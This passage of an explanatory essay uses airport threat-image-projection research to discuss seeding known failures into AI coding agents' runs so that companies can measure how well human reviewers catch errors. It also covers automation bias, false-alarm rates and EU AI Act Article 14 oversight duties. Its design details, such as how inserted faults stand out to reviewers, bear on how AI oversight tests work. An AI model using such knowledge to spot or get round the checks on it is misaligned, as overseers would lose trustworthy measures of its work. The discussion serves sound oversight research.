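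*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million false threats, which appeared in about 2.9% of bags. It also included the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Screeners who found more of the false threats were also more likely to find the real items. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, less than their hit rate on the false threats, so a screener who finds 90% of the false threats won't necessarily catch 90% of real bombs.

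Comparing individuals fairly takes a lot of data. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences between them, and the rest is noise. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 false threats per screener at first. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took 214 on average. An agent reviewer who gets one seeded failure a week would need about two years to see 100. Most companies could therefore use seeded failures to compare displays or whole teams, but not to rank their reviewers.

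The measurement also got worse over time. As average hit rates rose towards and above 90%, screeners' scores became too similar to tell apart. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 false threats, more than any screener had seen. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of these images a year. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more of them, especially the easy ones, when the hit rate nears 90%.

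Some of the false threats also look false. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. They judged 34% to have a visible flaw, such as a knife passing through the heel of a shoe, or to show an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Screeners might learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons. A fault inserted into an agent's run could stand out similarly, for instance if the code is in a different style or the log skips a step. Real past failures are safer material, provided the reviewers haven't already seen them.

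The airport's data contain no usable false-alarm rate, so the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity or the response criterion. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Similarly, code reviewers send back sound changes for reasons such as style. To get a false-alarm rate, a team has to also insert known good runs and ask reviewers why they object to a run.

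This gap matters more when people have something to gain from the score. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rate, which anyone can raise by reporting more bags. A company that paid reviewers for catching seeded failures without counting false alarms would encourage them to flag everything.

Screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no false threat. At the airport, a manual search or an explosives test follows such a message, so a real threat can still be found. A team using seeded failures would likewise need to re-examine every real run that a reviewer objects to. It would also have to block any seeded change from going live, even if the reviewer approves it.

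EDPS presents the airport system as an example for other kinds of oversight and says that its unpredictability prevents complacency. The study by Buser and colleagues doesn't establish that, because they tested whether the system measures performance well and had no comparison with screeners who worked without it. The idea is plausible, given what Becker and colleagues found with extra targets, but it also complicates a test, because reviewers who know that the queue contains seeded failures may be more careful than usual. The results may then not hold after the team stops adding them.

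### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, among other things. Awareness by itself is weak protection, since a warning alone did little for the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the start date is now 2 August 2028. A coding agent that changes login sessions for an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

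The EDPS's September 2025 paper describes why a legal duty to have a human overseer can achieve little, though it doesn't interpret the law. It lists assumptions that are often false, including that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that explanations improve oversight, and that overseers have the authority and the means to overrule the system. It illustrates the last with a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories to decide how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade such changes.

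Reviewers who lack the time or permission to object would do badly in any test with seeded failures, but a better display wouldn't help them much. A team that finds a low hit rate should therefore check for these constraints before it redesigns the screen.

Article 14 doesn't require proof that overseers catch errors, set a minimum hit rate, or call for seeded failures. A regulator could argue that oversight is effective only if it works in practice, but the article doesn't specify how to measure that. The EDPS says standard measures of oversight performance are urgently needed.

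Aviation security comes much closer to such a requirement. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate on false threats falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. The AI Act could hardly copy this rule directly. A single minimum would make little sense for tasks as different as checking loan decisions and reading medical scans, and a rule based on hit rates alone would reward people for objecting to everything.

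Drawing on a 2023 proposal by Laux, EDPS makes the more modest suggestion that organisations share the results of empirical tests of their human oversight. Each organisation could choose a test that suited its work, but it would have to report how many errors its reviewers missed.
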